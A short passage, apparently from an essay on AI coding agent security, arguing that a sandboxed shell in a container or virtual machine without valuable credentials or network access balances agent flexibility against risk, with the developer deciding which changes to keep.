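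The most serious objection to narrow tools is that they limit what agents can do. Developers use coding agents because the agents can investigate an unfamiliar problem with whatever commands they need, and nobody can provide a separate tool for every case. For this kind of work, a shell in a container or virtual machine is a reasonable compromise if it has no valuable credentials and little or no network access. The agent can then try almost anything on a copy of the project, and the developer decides which changes to keep.
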